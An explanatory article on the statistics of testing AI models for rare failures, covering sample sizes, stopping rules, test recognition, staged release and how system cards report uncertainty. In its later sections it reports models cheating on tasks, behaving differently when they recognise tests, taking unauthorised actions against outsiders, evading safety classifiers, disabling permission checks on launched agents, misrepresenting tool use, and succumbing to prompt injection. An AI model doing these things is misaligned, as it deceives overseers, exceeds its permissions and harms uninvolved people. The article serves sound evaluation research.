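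Another guide is the cost per success, the cost of a run divided by its chance of success. AISI found that this cost falls and then rises as the token budget grows, because very short runs rarely succeed and very long ones often continue after a fatal mistake. Suppose a $5 run succeeds 1% of the time, a $20 run 10% and a $100 run 20%. The costs per success are $500, $200 and $500, so an attacker would get the most successes per dollar from $20 runs. But a developer that tested only at $20 would miss anything the agent needs $100 to do, which may be the most dangerous thing it can do.

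More tokens don't always help. On a test of medical conversations, every model AISI tried reached its best score within the usual budget. Hugging Face reports that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the leaderboard's runs. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code.

For the assistant, the number of messages in a conversation may matter more than the number of tokens it can use in a reply. If some failures appear only after 50 messages, tests that end after five can't find them, no matter how many tests the developer runs.

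### More prompts or more repeats

Once the developer has chosen the length of a test, it has to decide how many different prompts to write and how many times to repeat each one. With m prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the measured failure rate is (σ_B² + σ_W²/K)/m, where σ_B² and σ_W² are the between-prompt and within-prompt variances. If a new prompt costs c_p and an answer costs c_a, the budget is

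B = m(c_p + K c_a).

Solving this for m and substituting gives

variance = (σ_B² + σ_W²/K)(c_p + K c_a)/B.

Only two of the terms depend on K when the brackets are multiplied out. One is σ_B² c_a K, which grows with K, and the other is σ_W² c_p/K, which shrinks. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

K = √[(σ_W²/σ_B²) × (c_p/c_a)].

If the assistant's intra-cluster correlation is 0.1, σ_W² is nine times σ_B². If each prompt costs $2 and each answer costs 50 cents, the best number of answers per prompt, K, is √(9 × 4), or six. On the same budget, ten answers per prompt would raise the variance by only 6%, but a single answer would double it. If the correlation were 0.5, the best K would be two, and using six would raise the variance by 30%.

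If new prompts are free, the best plan is to sample one answer per prompt, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) also derives. New prompts are nearly free for a developer that can take them from millions of past conversations.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen et al., 2026) derives the same formula for K and estimates its inputs from real results. Sixteen models attempted 99 programming problems, five times each under two sets of instructions. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so repeats added little. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the confidence interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Repeats were worthwhile only if adding a new problem cost more than about 3.5 times as much as generating another answer. These figures come from a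 temperature of 0.3, and answers would probably vary more at a higher setting.

Zhou and colleagues recommend a pilot with two or three runs per problem to estimate the two variances, though the assistant's failures are probably too rare for a pilot to help.

When a test runs out of new questions, rewording the instructions can be more useful than repeating the same prompts exactly. On the MMLU exam, Messing found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. His method therefore spends the budget first on new questions, then on different wordings of the instructions. A plan that used only one wording stopped improving once it had used every question.

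### Putting tests where failures do most harm

If the tests copy real use, most of them will be ordinary conversations. If 1% of the assistant's conversations concern self-harm, only 300 of the 30,000 tests will. The developer could instead divide its tests among topics, which statisticians call strata, and run more of them on the dangerous ones.

In 1934 the statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a sample so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible. Including the cost of each test and the harm done by each failure gives

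n_h ∝ L_h × W_h × σ_h/√c_h,

where n_h is the number of tests for topic h, L_h is the harm from one failure, W_h is the topic's share of real use, σ_h is the standard deviation of its pass-or-fail results and c_h is the cost of a test.

Suppose a failure about self-harm is 100 times as harmful as any other, and the developer expects the same failure rate and cost per test in every topic. The formula then gives about half the tests to self-harm. The table compares this plan with one that divides tests according to real use, assuming that no test finds a failure. Each failure figure is a separate upper bound for the first month.

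| Plan | Tests on self-harm | Possible failures about self-harm | Tests on other topics | Possible failures on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow real use | 300 | 100 | 29,700 | 100 |
| Weight by harm | 15,000 | 2 | 15,000 | 198 |

The second plan allows almost twice as many ordinary failures but reduces the possible number of serious ones fiftyfold. It works only if the developer has judged the harms sensibly and knows which conversations belong to which topic.

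Neyman's formula can allocate tests badly if the developer estimates σ_h from a small pilot. A topic with no failures in the pilot has an estimated σ_h of zero, so the formula allocates it no further tests, even though the pilot may have included too few tests on that topic to reveal a failure. Each topic therefore needs a minimum number of tests, or a value of σ_h based on a cautious guess at its failure rate.

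Cheap screening can make the same budget cover more prompts. Suppose a small model reads 150,000 realistic prompts at five cents each and picks out the riskiest 10%. The developer then runs full tests on those 15,000 at 50 cents each, for the same total of $15,000. If the screen catches 80% of the conversations in which the assistant would fail, and none of the full tests finds a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/(150,000 × 0.8), or 2.5 in 100,000. That means up to 25 failures in the first month, compared with up to 100 if the developer had spent all the money on plain tests.

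If the screen catches only 20% of those conversations, the bound is no better than the one from plain tests, and below 20% it is worse. The developer can't measure this percentage without examples of real failures, and the screen is most likely to miss kinds of failure that nobody has seen.

A simpler form of screening starts with the tests the model is most likely to fail. A few hundred prompts that earlier models failed may be enough to reject a bad model for a few hundred dollars. Passing them isn't enough for release, but it lowers the risk of wasting money on the expensive test.

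### Why smaller benchmarks lose rare failures

Researchers have found ways to shrink some benchmarks. Hugging Face describes a study of HELM, a large collection of language-model tests, in which cutting the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 gave nearly the same ranking of models. Another method, tinyBenchmarks, replaces the 14,000 questions of MMLU with 100 and estimates the full score to within about two percentage points.

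Such large reductions are possible because many questions don't help rank models. If every model gets a question right, removing it doesn't change the ranking. But a prompt that every earlier model handled safely can still be valuable in a safety test, because the new model may be the first to fail on it.

One method for testing agents keeps only the tasks that earlier agents completed between 30% and 70% of the time. This cuts the cost of testing by a factor of two to 3.5 while preserving the agents' ranking. Applied to a safety test, the method would drop any prompt on which models fail one time in 1,000, because a 99.9% pass rate is outside that range.

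The precision is also far too low for a release limit. An error of two percentage points is 2,000 times the assistant's tolerable rate, and 100 tests with no failures give an upper bound of about 3% on the failure rate. AISI's *Optimal stopping* points out that methods for choosing the most informative tasks usually need a bank of tasks of known difficulty. New safety tests may not have one.

Smaller benchmarks are still useful for checking whether a new model has become worse at mathematics or translation. Money saved on those checks can pay for more safety tests.

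### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

A developer can leave the number of tests open if it sets the rule for stopping in advance. Abraham Wald devised such a rule for quality control in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test compares two failure rates after every trial and stops as soon as the evidence clearly favours one of them.

Suppose the developer wants to distinguish a good assistant, which fails once in 100,000 conversations, from a bad one, which fails once in 10,000, and accepts a 5% chance of error in either direction. The likelihood ratio starts at 1 and rises as evidence against the assistant grows. Each test the assistant passes multiplies the ratio by 0.9999/0.99999, or about 0.99991, and each failure multiplies it by about ten.

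Wald's rule accepts the model when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. With no failures, the number of tests needed for acceptance is

ln 19/0.00009 ≈ 32,700.

Undoing the effect of one failure takes another ln 10/0.00009, or about 25,600, clean tests.

| Failures so far | Reject if the latest came by test number | Otherwise accept at test number |
|---|---|---|
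| 0 | – | 32,700 |
| 1 | never | 58,300 |
| 2 | 18,500 | 83,900 |
| 3 | 44,000 | 109,500 |

For a good assistant, the test takes about 41,600 trials on average. A fixed test that allows two failures has similar error rates but always takes about 63,000. A bad assistant has a 55% chance of being rejected within the first 18,500 trials, so the developer often avoids paying for the rest.

The developer's 30,000 tests are just short of the 32,700 needed to accept the assistant, and even acceptance would not show that it meets its limit. The test only controls the chance of accepting an assistant that fails at least once in 10,000 conversations, which is ten times the tolerable rate. An assistant that fails four times in 100,000 would pass more than half the time. To treat 1 in 100,000 as the bad rate and 1 in a million as the good one, the developer would need about 327,000 tests without a failure,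 slightly more than the rule of three requires. Wald's rule saves money when failures appear early or when a fixed test would have to allow for several of them, but not when the model never fails.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a free tool released by AISI that stops a test once its estimate is precise enough. As results come in, optstop calculates a 97% credible interval for the success rate, a range that has a 97% probability of containing the rate if the tool's statistical model is right. By default, it stops when the interval is less than five percentage points wide. It applies this rule to repeated attempts at one question and to whole groups of questions. It can also stop when further results barely narrow the interval.

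Pilditch tried optstop in nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts at each question. He ran all the planned trials, then checked where optstop would have stopped. Stopping there would have saved 57% to 97% of the trials and changed the scores by an average of only 0.6 percentage points.

Stopping early is riskier when successes are rare, because the first few hundred trials may contain none. So when the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the threshold, which means the actual interval must be narrower than one percentage point before the tool can stop. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, since the lowest success rate was about 5%. Pilditch tested it separately on artificial data with a 0.65% success rate. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7% without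 the safeguard, compared with 910 trials and an estimate of 0.8% with it.

These defaults are too coarse for the assistant. One percentage point is 1,000 failures per 100,000 conversations, and the limit is one failure per 100,000. With a simple Bayesian model that initially treats all failure rates as equally likely, about 350 tests without a failure would make the interval narrow enough to stop testing. An assistant that failed once in 1,000 conversations would have a 70% chance of passing all 350.

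The safeguard also applies only to low scores. If the developer records each safe reply as a success, a nearly perfect assistant scores close to 100% and the safeguard never takes effect. Under the same simple model, the test could then stop after about 70 safe replies. For the safeguard to apply, the developer would have to record unsafe replies as successes instead.

A much smaller threshold wouldn't fix the problem. To keep its calculations stable, optstop's model for pass-or-fail results restricts the success rate on every question to between 0.25% and 99.75%. It therefore can't estimate a failure rate below about 1 in 400, which is 250 times the assistant's limit. In simulations with more moderate rates, intervals that should have contained the true rate 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time.

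The tool is better suited to measuring common outcomes, such as how often an agent completes a programming task. Pilditch suggests using the computing power it saves to study rare events and the limits of what a model can do.

### Retesting until a model passes

When a model fails its release test, the developer will usually patch it and test again. Suppose the model's failure rate is exactly at the limit and none of the patches helps. Each test has a 5% chance of passing it, so the chance that it passes at least one of five is

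1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%.

After 14 tries, it is more likely than not to have passed. The same happens if the developer trains several versions of a model and releases whichever one passes. The final test report may look flawless because it covers only the last attempt.

Reusing the same prompts makes the problem worse. Suppose the assistant fails on one prompt in 10,000, for many unrelated reasons, and 30,000 tests reveal three failures. If the developer trains it to handle those three prompts, it could then pass the same test even though its failure rate in real use has hardly changed. Patched models should be tested on new prompts, which the developer shouldn't use for training until the test is over.

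The developer can also divide the 5% chance of error among its attempts. If it plans for up to five, it can allow 1% for each, which keeps the total just under 5%. To pass, an attempt then needs about 461,000 tests in a row without a failure instead of 300,000, which costs about $230,000. Failed attempts are usually much cheaper, because the developer can stop at the first failure. Rejecting an assistant that fails once in 10,000 conversations would take 10,000 tests on average and cost about $5,000.

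If the developer doesn't know how many attempts it will need, it can allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first, 1.25% on the second, and half the previous amount on each later attempt, so the total never exceeds 5%. The first attempt then needs about 369,000 clean tests. Each later attempt needs about 69,000 more than the one before, which adds about $35,000 to the cost of passing.

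## Whether test results hold after release

Suppose the developer spends the $150,000, runs 300,000 tests and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 in 100,000, but only for conversations drawn from the same population as the tests. The result alone gives no bound for any other population. For example, suppose the assistant fails whenever a user uploads a document, and never otherwise. If no test includes a document, the assistant will pass all 300,000, but if 99% of real conversations include one, it will fail 99% of the time after release.

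To apply the test results to real use, the developer has to assume something about how the two differ. It could assume, for instance, that no kind of conversation is more than three times as common in real use as in the tests. The real failure rate would then be at most three times the tested rate, so a bound of 1 in 100,000 from the tests would become 3 in 100,000. The developer can check this assumption only for the kinds of conversation it has thought of.

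Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries, measuring similarity in both wording and meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only about 0.06 for similarity to the real queries. The two benchmarks were also about as different from each other as from the real queries, so a model that passes both may not have been tested on anything like its users' conversations.

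The real queries came from ordinary users, not attackers. A benchmark of harmful requests could differ greatly from ordinary use and still resemble what attackers send, as its designers intend. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle whether it does. Similarity of wording also can't be used to calculate a limit on how much the failure rates differ.

### Describing real use

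Software engineers build an operational profile, the π(x) in the failure-rate formula, by listing the kinds of input a system will receive and estimating how common each is. They then weight the test results by those estimates. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues do this for language models at several levels, such as coding as a whole and Python within it.

Suppose the assistant fails in 1 in 10,000 medical conversations and never in other conversations. If 5% of conversations are medical, the overall rate is 0.5 in 100,000, half the limit. If a hospital chain signs up and the share rises to 30%, the rate becomes 3 in 100,000. With a profile, the developer can calculate this before the hospitals start using the assistant, without running new tests.

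The method assumes that each task starts in a fresh session. If the software has memory, a failure can depend on everything it has received since it was last reset, so the profile has to describe whole histories instead of single requests. Profiles also go out of date. At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues found that the typical failure rate varied more during a single model's release than between successive models, partly because the model's standing instructions changed.

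### When the model recognises the test

Even a test that perfectly copies users' requests can mispredict how a model will behave after release if the model can tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models which of 746 transcripts came from tests (413) and which from real use (333). Each model's score is the probability that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5, and the models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Within each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

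A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried to measure the effect by adding one line to a task on which models often cheat, telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative, and peralice chose the task and wording most likely to show a difference.

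Suppose a developer tests only with the extra line, but real use resembles the version without it. After 100 tests, the 95% interval would extend about five percentage points either side of 7%. After 30,000 tests, it would extend only 0.3 points, but it would still be centred on 7% when the true rate was 34%. More tests narrow the interval without moving it towards the true rate, because recognition biases every test in the same direction.

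The same problem weakens a result with no failures. If the assistant recognises a share a of its tests and never fails on those, its measured failure rate is (1 − a) times its real one. If it passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90% of them, the upper bound on its real failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 10 in 10,000. This assumes that the assistant is equally likely to recognise every kind of prompt. If it recognises exactly the prompts on which it would otherwise fail, the test results place no upper bound on its real failure rate.

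Kaur argues more generally that if a model may behave well because it is being tested, there is a limit to what all the tests together can reveal. Suppose a dangerous model has a 10% chance of recognising every test and passing. Even if an acceptable model always passed, a clean result could then cut the odds of danger by at most a factor of ten, however many tests the developer ran.

A model that recognises it is being tested can also look worse than it is. In July 2026, during security tests at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the tests. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes the institute's inquiry. The full report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), includes a follow-up in which eight models faced 100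 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted a similar attack on outsiders in 60% of runs, and newer Anthropic models did so in 1% or fewer.

Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of this fall came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests, because Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer models did so much more often. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attempted the attack in 32% of runs, but it stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have behaved better if it had believed that real people were at risk. Since recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse, a developer can't correct for the bias by adding a fixed safety margin.

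More realistic tests should help results hold after release. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) built scenarios that models did not reliably distinguish from real use, though the models could still tell the two apart when prompted.

### Tests built from past conversations

A developer can avoid inventing scenarios by reusing real ones. OpenAI researchers described such "production evaluations" in December 2025, and Williams and colleagues developed the method into simulated deployment. When classifying transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of the simulated ones and 5.4% of those from real traffic as tests. For six types of traditional test, it labelled between 98.9% and 100% of transcripts as tests, mostly because of obvious clues such as exam-style questions.

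Williams and colleagues predicted how often GPT-5.4 would show each of 20 types of misbehavior, then measured the rates after release. The table shows six of these types, with the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, predicted | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
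| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate of this behavior was 21 times too low, so a developer with a limit of 10 in 100,000 would have passed a model whose actual rate was more than three times that limit.

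Overall, the simulation did no better than assuming that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. It was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. It was more useful when failure rates had changed, beating the no-change assumption for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The researchers revised their method and predictions after GPT-5.4 came out, but before they looked at the outcomes.

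Most of the large errors remained when GPT-5.4 answered again in its own real conversations, so the main cause was the test software, not a change in what users asked. With a perfect copy of the production software, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. Some of the differences between the test and production software can be fixed, but this is harder when the model uses tools, because a web page or a company's files may have changed since the original conversation.

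In a test of coding agents, a second language model imitated the tools' responses, and a third tried to pick the real run from each pair of real and simulated ones. When the simulator had little information about the original setting, the third model mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of past tool responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

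Outsiders can use public conversations instead. With WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024, the predictions were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private data. Li and colleagues point out that both kinds of transcript also carry traces of the model that wrote them, which affect how test-like they seem. Replacing up to nine of the final messages did not remove this effect.

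Basing tests on real conversations doesn't make rare failures easier to find. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. OpenAI considers traditional tests better for rare but severe risks.

### Releasing in stages

The developer can first release the assistant to a small group and monitor every conversation to bound the failure rate before letting more people in. These conversations are a sample of real use, which tests are meant to approximate. The table shows the bounds if monitoring finds no failures, and the number of failures that a bad assistant would cause during this limited release.

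| Monitored conversations | Bound per 100,000 if monitoring catches every failure | Bound if it catches half | Average failures at a true rate of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 30 | 60 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 3 | 6 | 10 |
| 300,000 | 1 | 2 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 100 |

The first 10,000 conversations give a weaker bound than the 30,000 tests did, but it applies to real users. At full volume, the assistant would take about nine days to reach 300,000 conversations, which is enough to show that it meets its limit. Early users may still differ from later ones. Volunteers tend to be enthusiasts, and an attacker may wait until the assistant is widely available, so applying results from one stage to the next also requires a linking assumption.

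Monitoring is less useful when failures take time to surface. Suppose the assistant fails once in 1,000 conversations and each failure takes two weeks to come to light, perhaps because users notice bad advice only after following it. At full volume, the assistant would have about 467,000 conversations and 467 failures in those two weeks before anyone noticed a failure. If the developer limited the first two weeks to 10,000 conversations, the assistant would fail about ten times. Each stage of the release should therefore last longer than failures take to surface, and the developer should count only conversations old enough for a failure to have been noticed.

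Incidents can go undetected for months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in July 2026. The scan missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, which dated from January and was not discovered until August.

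Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but finding all four known cases only shows, with 95% confidence, that the search catches more than 47% of such cases. Even that figure is optimistic, because Anthropic already knew what these four looked like.

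### Failures that must not happen once

Staged release detects failures by letting some happen, so it suits only failures that the developer can tolerate. At a million conversations a month, it would take 300 years to collect the 3.6 billion catastrophe-free conversations needed for the assistant's catastrophe limit. An assistant ten times over the limit would still have about a 90% chance of getting through its first year without a catastrophe. A year without one would therefore be almost no evidence that the assistant meets the limit, and in the other 10% of cases the developer would learn of the problem only after a catastrophe had happened.

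In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli similarly argued that testing can't establish the reliability that aircraft software needs. Showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure, or 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They also considered having separate teams write versions of the same program, so that if one failed, another could still work. The calculated benefit depends on the versions failing independently, and they argued that no feasible experiment could show this for such rare failures.

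Time is less of an obstacle for language models, because a developer can run many copies in parallel. At 50 cents each, 3.6 billion tests would cost $1.8 billion, which is expensive but possible. It would be harder to make the tests match real use so closely that even a kind of conversation that occurs once in a billion appeared as often as it does in real use.

Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), asked how long software with a clean record would keep working. If someone starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and n uses have gone well, the probability that the next m will also go well is approximately

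n/(n + m).

A system that has run a million times without a failure therefore has only an even chance of running another million without one. After passing 30,000 tests in a row, the assistant would have about a 3% chance of getting through its first million conversations without a failure. For a 99% chance, it would need to pass 99 million tests in a row. A person with good reasons to expect very few failures could be more confident, but mainly because of those reasons and not the tests.

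### What driverless cars have shown

Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same arithmetic to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND. The US death rate from crashes was 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that the rate for driverless cars was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of continuous driving at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles.

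Waymo's driverless cars have since covered roughly 275 million miles, and the company reports far fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers. That is far enough to measure the rate of injury crashes well, but not the rate of deaths, which are much rarer. At the death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, about three deaths would be expected on average over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just pass their test.

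A large total can also include few examples of a particular situation. If one mile in 1,000 ran through roadworks, 275 million miles without a death would include only 275,000 miles of roadworks, and the upper bound on the death rate there would be 1,000 times higher. Regulators could let Waymo gather evidence on public roads because society already accepts the loss from a single crash when humans drive. There is no similar way to gather evidence about a model that might help cause an epidemic.

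### Evidence besides tests

For such failures, a developer has to rely partly on safeguards, evidence from inside the model and limits on use. The effect of a safeguard such as a filter is hard to quantify, because unusual inputs may cause the model and the filter to fail together. Butler and Finelli saw the same problem with multiple versions of a program. Suppose the assistant fails once in 10,000 conversations. If a filter blocks 99% of these failures, the remaining rate is 1 in a million. But if a tenth of the failures are of a kind that the filter never detects, and it blocks 99% of the rest, about 11% get through and the rate is 1.1 in 100,000.

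Examining a model's internal signals can help developers address test recognition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six open models it covers represent tests and real use differently in at least some layers. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers changed models' safety-related behaviour by altering such signals. A developer could suppress the signal and check whether failures become more common, though suppressing it might also disrupt other parts of the model.

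Internal evidence is still hard to turn into a failure rate. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's tools linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice by Claude Mythos 5.2 in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema notes that Anthropic's published results don't show whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

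Limits on use are the easiest to put into the calculation. If the developer offered the assistant's riskiest abilities only to vetted customers, and relevant conversations fell from 12 million a year to 120,000, the failure rate could be 100 times higher for the same 1% annual chance of catastrophe. The number of clean tests needed would drop from 3.6 billion to 36 million. Vetting should also remove many attackers, but nobody knows what share.

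Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes such an arrangement. Claude Fable 5.1, which anyone can use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, which is limited to vetted users, are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic combines its evidence about risks from misaligned models in words instead of numbers. Its *Risk Report* (2026) judges hidden, severe misalignment "somewhat unlikely" on some grounds and "unlikely" on others, and calls it "very unlikely" overall. That conclusion is stronger than any of those judgements, which is reasonable only if the grounds are at least partly independent. The report also acknowledges that Anthropic's models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, which would weaken several of those grounds at once.

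## How published evaluations report uncertainty

Outsiders can check the conclusions of the assistant's developer only if its published results include the right numbers. AI companies usually publish such results in a system card, a report on a new model's abilities, safety tests and safeguards.

Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from 2023 to May 2025, covering models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result gave exact numbers of failures and trials for a harm that either happened or didn't. This was presumably the Claude 2 result of four cases in 328 prompts. None of the nine reported how strongly the trials depended on one another, so readers couldn't calculate an effective sample size. Kaur calls the review preliminary and is developing a fuller audit separately. The review also predates the current system cards, some of which do better.

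### Finding the counts behind a percentage

Some of the most detailed reporting concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of an AI agent that reads it. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, gives both a rate and a count for attacks on web-browsing agents: 0.68%, or 1 in 148. The percentages for two older models also match whole numbers out of 148, so a reader can calculate confidence bounds for all three models. For the later Claude Opus 5, The Decoder reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios.

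| Model | Successful attacks | Reported rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, with safeguards | 11 of 148 | 7.43% | 12.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6, with safeguards | 6 of 148 | 4.05% | 7.8% |
| Mythos Preview, no safeguards | 1 of 148 | 0.68% | 3.2% |
| Mythos Preview, with safeguards | 0 of 148 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0 of 129 | 0% | 2.3% |

These bounds treat the scenarios as independent. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from 11 successes to none, but it could easily explain the difference between one and none. Opus 5's perfect score gives a slightly weaker bound than Mythos Preview's because its test was smaller. According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes Opus 5 as nearly immune to prompt injection in the company's own software. A bound of 2.3% would still allow up to 230 successes in 10,000 attacks.

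Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Opus 4.6 reports attack results separately by type of software, number of attempts and use of safeguards, according to VentureBeat. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded even with 200 attempts. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. A customer who only wanted the coding agent could not have judged its risk from a single average of these results.

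The percentages also suggest that the computer-use test was small. Readers wouldn't need to guess its size if companies always printed the counts. The last two percentages equal 11/14 and 8/14, so Anthropic may have used only 14 scenarios, or a multiple of 14. The rates for Mythos Preview in the same kind of test, 0.43% and 0.39%, match 12 and 11 successes in 2,800 attempts, which is 14 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If there were 14 scenarios, the safeguards protected three more of them. Even if no other outcome changed, a difference that large would arise by chance 25% of the time with safeguards that did nothing.

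### Results that need more numbers

In the executive summary of its September 2026 card, Anthropic reports that monitoring caught Claude Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and, very rarely, launching other agents with permission checks turned off. These cases made up "fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions", and 0.01% is ten times the assistant's limit. There were fewer than 100 cases if the company monitored a million completions, and fewer than 10,000 if it monitored 100 million. The figure leaves out anything the monitoring missed.

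According to the same summary, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Mythos 5 on factual accuracy but "within error bars". For harmful requests, the summary says only that the model gave undesirable responses "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models, and the rates appear in a later chapter. Many people read only the summary, so it should include error bars for the safety results too.

A ratio can be hard to interpret without counts. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* highlights a UK AI Security Institute test in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to compromise safety research. If Mythos 5 did so in seven of 100 runs and the older versions in one of 100, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time between equally safe models. If the counts were 70 and ten, in 1,000 runs each, chance would be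 very unlikely to produce such a gap.

Simula's researchers object mainly that the result appears beneath a reassuring headline. They found similar declines in safety in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 documentation. They also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, a common problem in the industry. But they credit Anthropic with disclosing more than OpenAI and Google about how its models compare with competitors' and whether test questions had leaked into the training data.

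The newer card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), gives exact counts for a small study with people. Thirteen of 16 participants working on bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, said they couldn't have finished the task within 16 hours without the model. Fourteen of 16 said the same about a task on rare earths. The 95% intervals are 54% to 96% for the first result and 62% to 98% for the second. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because participants worked in teams and may have influenced one another. The results are also participants' opinions, and a comparison with people who worked without the model would be stronger evidence.

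The card reports that awareness of being tested rose from 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5 to 43% for Mythos 5.2, but does not give the sample size. A difference this large could easily be due to chance with 100 transcripts per model, and would become statistically significant at about 370 per model. cheema credits Anthropic with a serious effort to measure this awareness, but criticises the company's confusing wording and incomplete disclosure of the results.

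OpenAI improved its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after release by adding a warning that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings, and by clarifying which tests it had built after training. It recorded both changes in a public log. The warning is correct, but an upper bound on the failure rate would also show how much the absence of failures does establish.

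### Two reading exercises

Suppose a company reports no harmful replies to 520 prompts. The failure rate is then below 0.57% with 95% confidence, so a million similar uses could produce up to about 5,700 failures. Some software would give 0.71%, because it calculates a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5% chance of error at the upper end. A report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

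Suppose an old model failed on nine of 400 prompts and a new one failed on three of a different 400. The company could truthfully announce that failures fell by two thirds. To judge whether the improvement is real, a reader can calculate a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if both models had the same failure rate. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.14, and another common method gives 0.15, both above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

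The new model failed less often in the test, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 94% fall in the failure rate to a 34% rise, so they don't show that the new model is no better. If the company had tested four times as many prompts and found 36 failures for the old model and 12 for the new one, the p-value would have been below 0.001.

### When the scenario is the unit

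Suppose a public ranking compares how often four models cheat across 25 scenarios. Model A cheats in 0.8% of runs, model B in 4.1%, model C in 8.0% and model D in 50.9%.

If each model attempted each of the 25 scenarios 40 times, or 1,000 runs per model, then models A, B and C cheated 8, 41 and 80 times. If the runs were independent, every difference between the models would be statistically significant. But runs of the same scenario are not independent. All of model A's cheating could have come from one scenario in which it cheated 20% of the time, and all of model C's from two scenarios in which it always cheated. With a different set of 25 scenarios, the models might rank in a different order.

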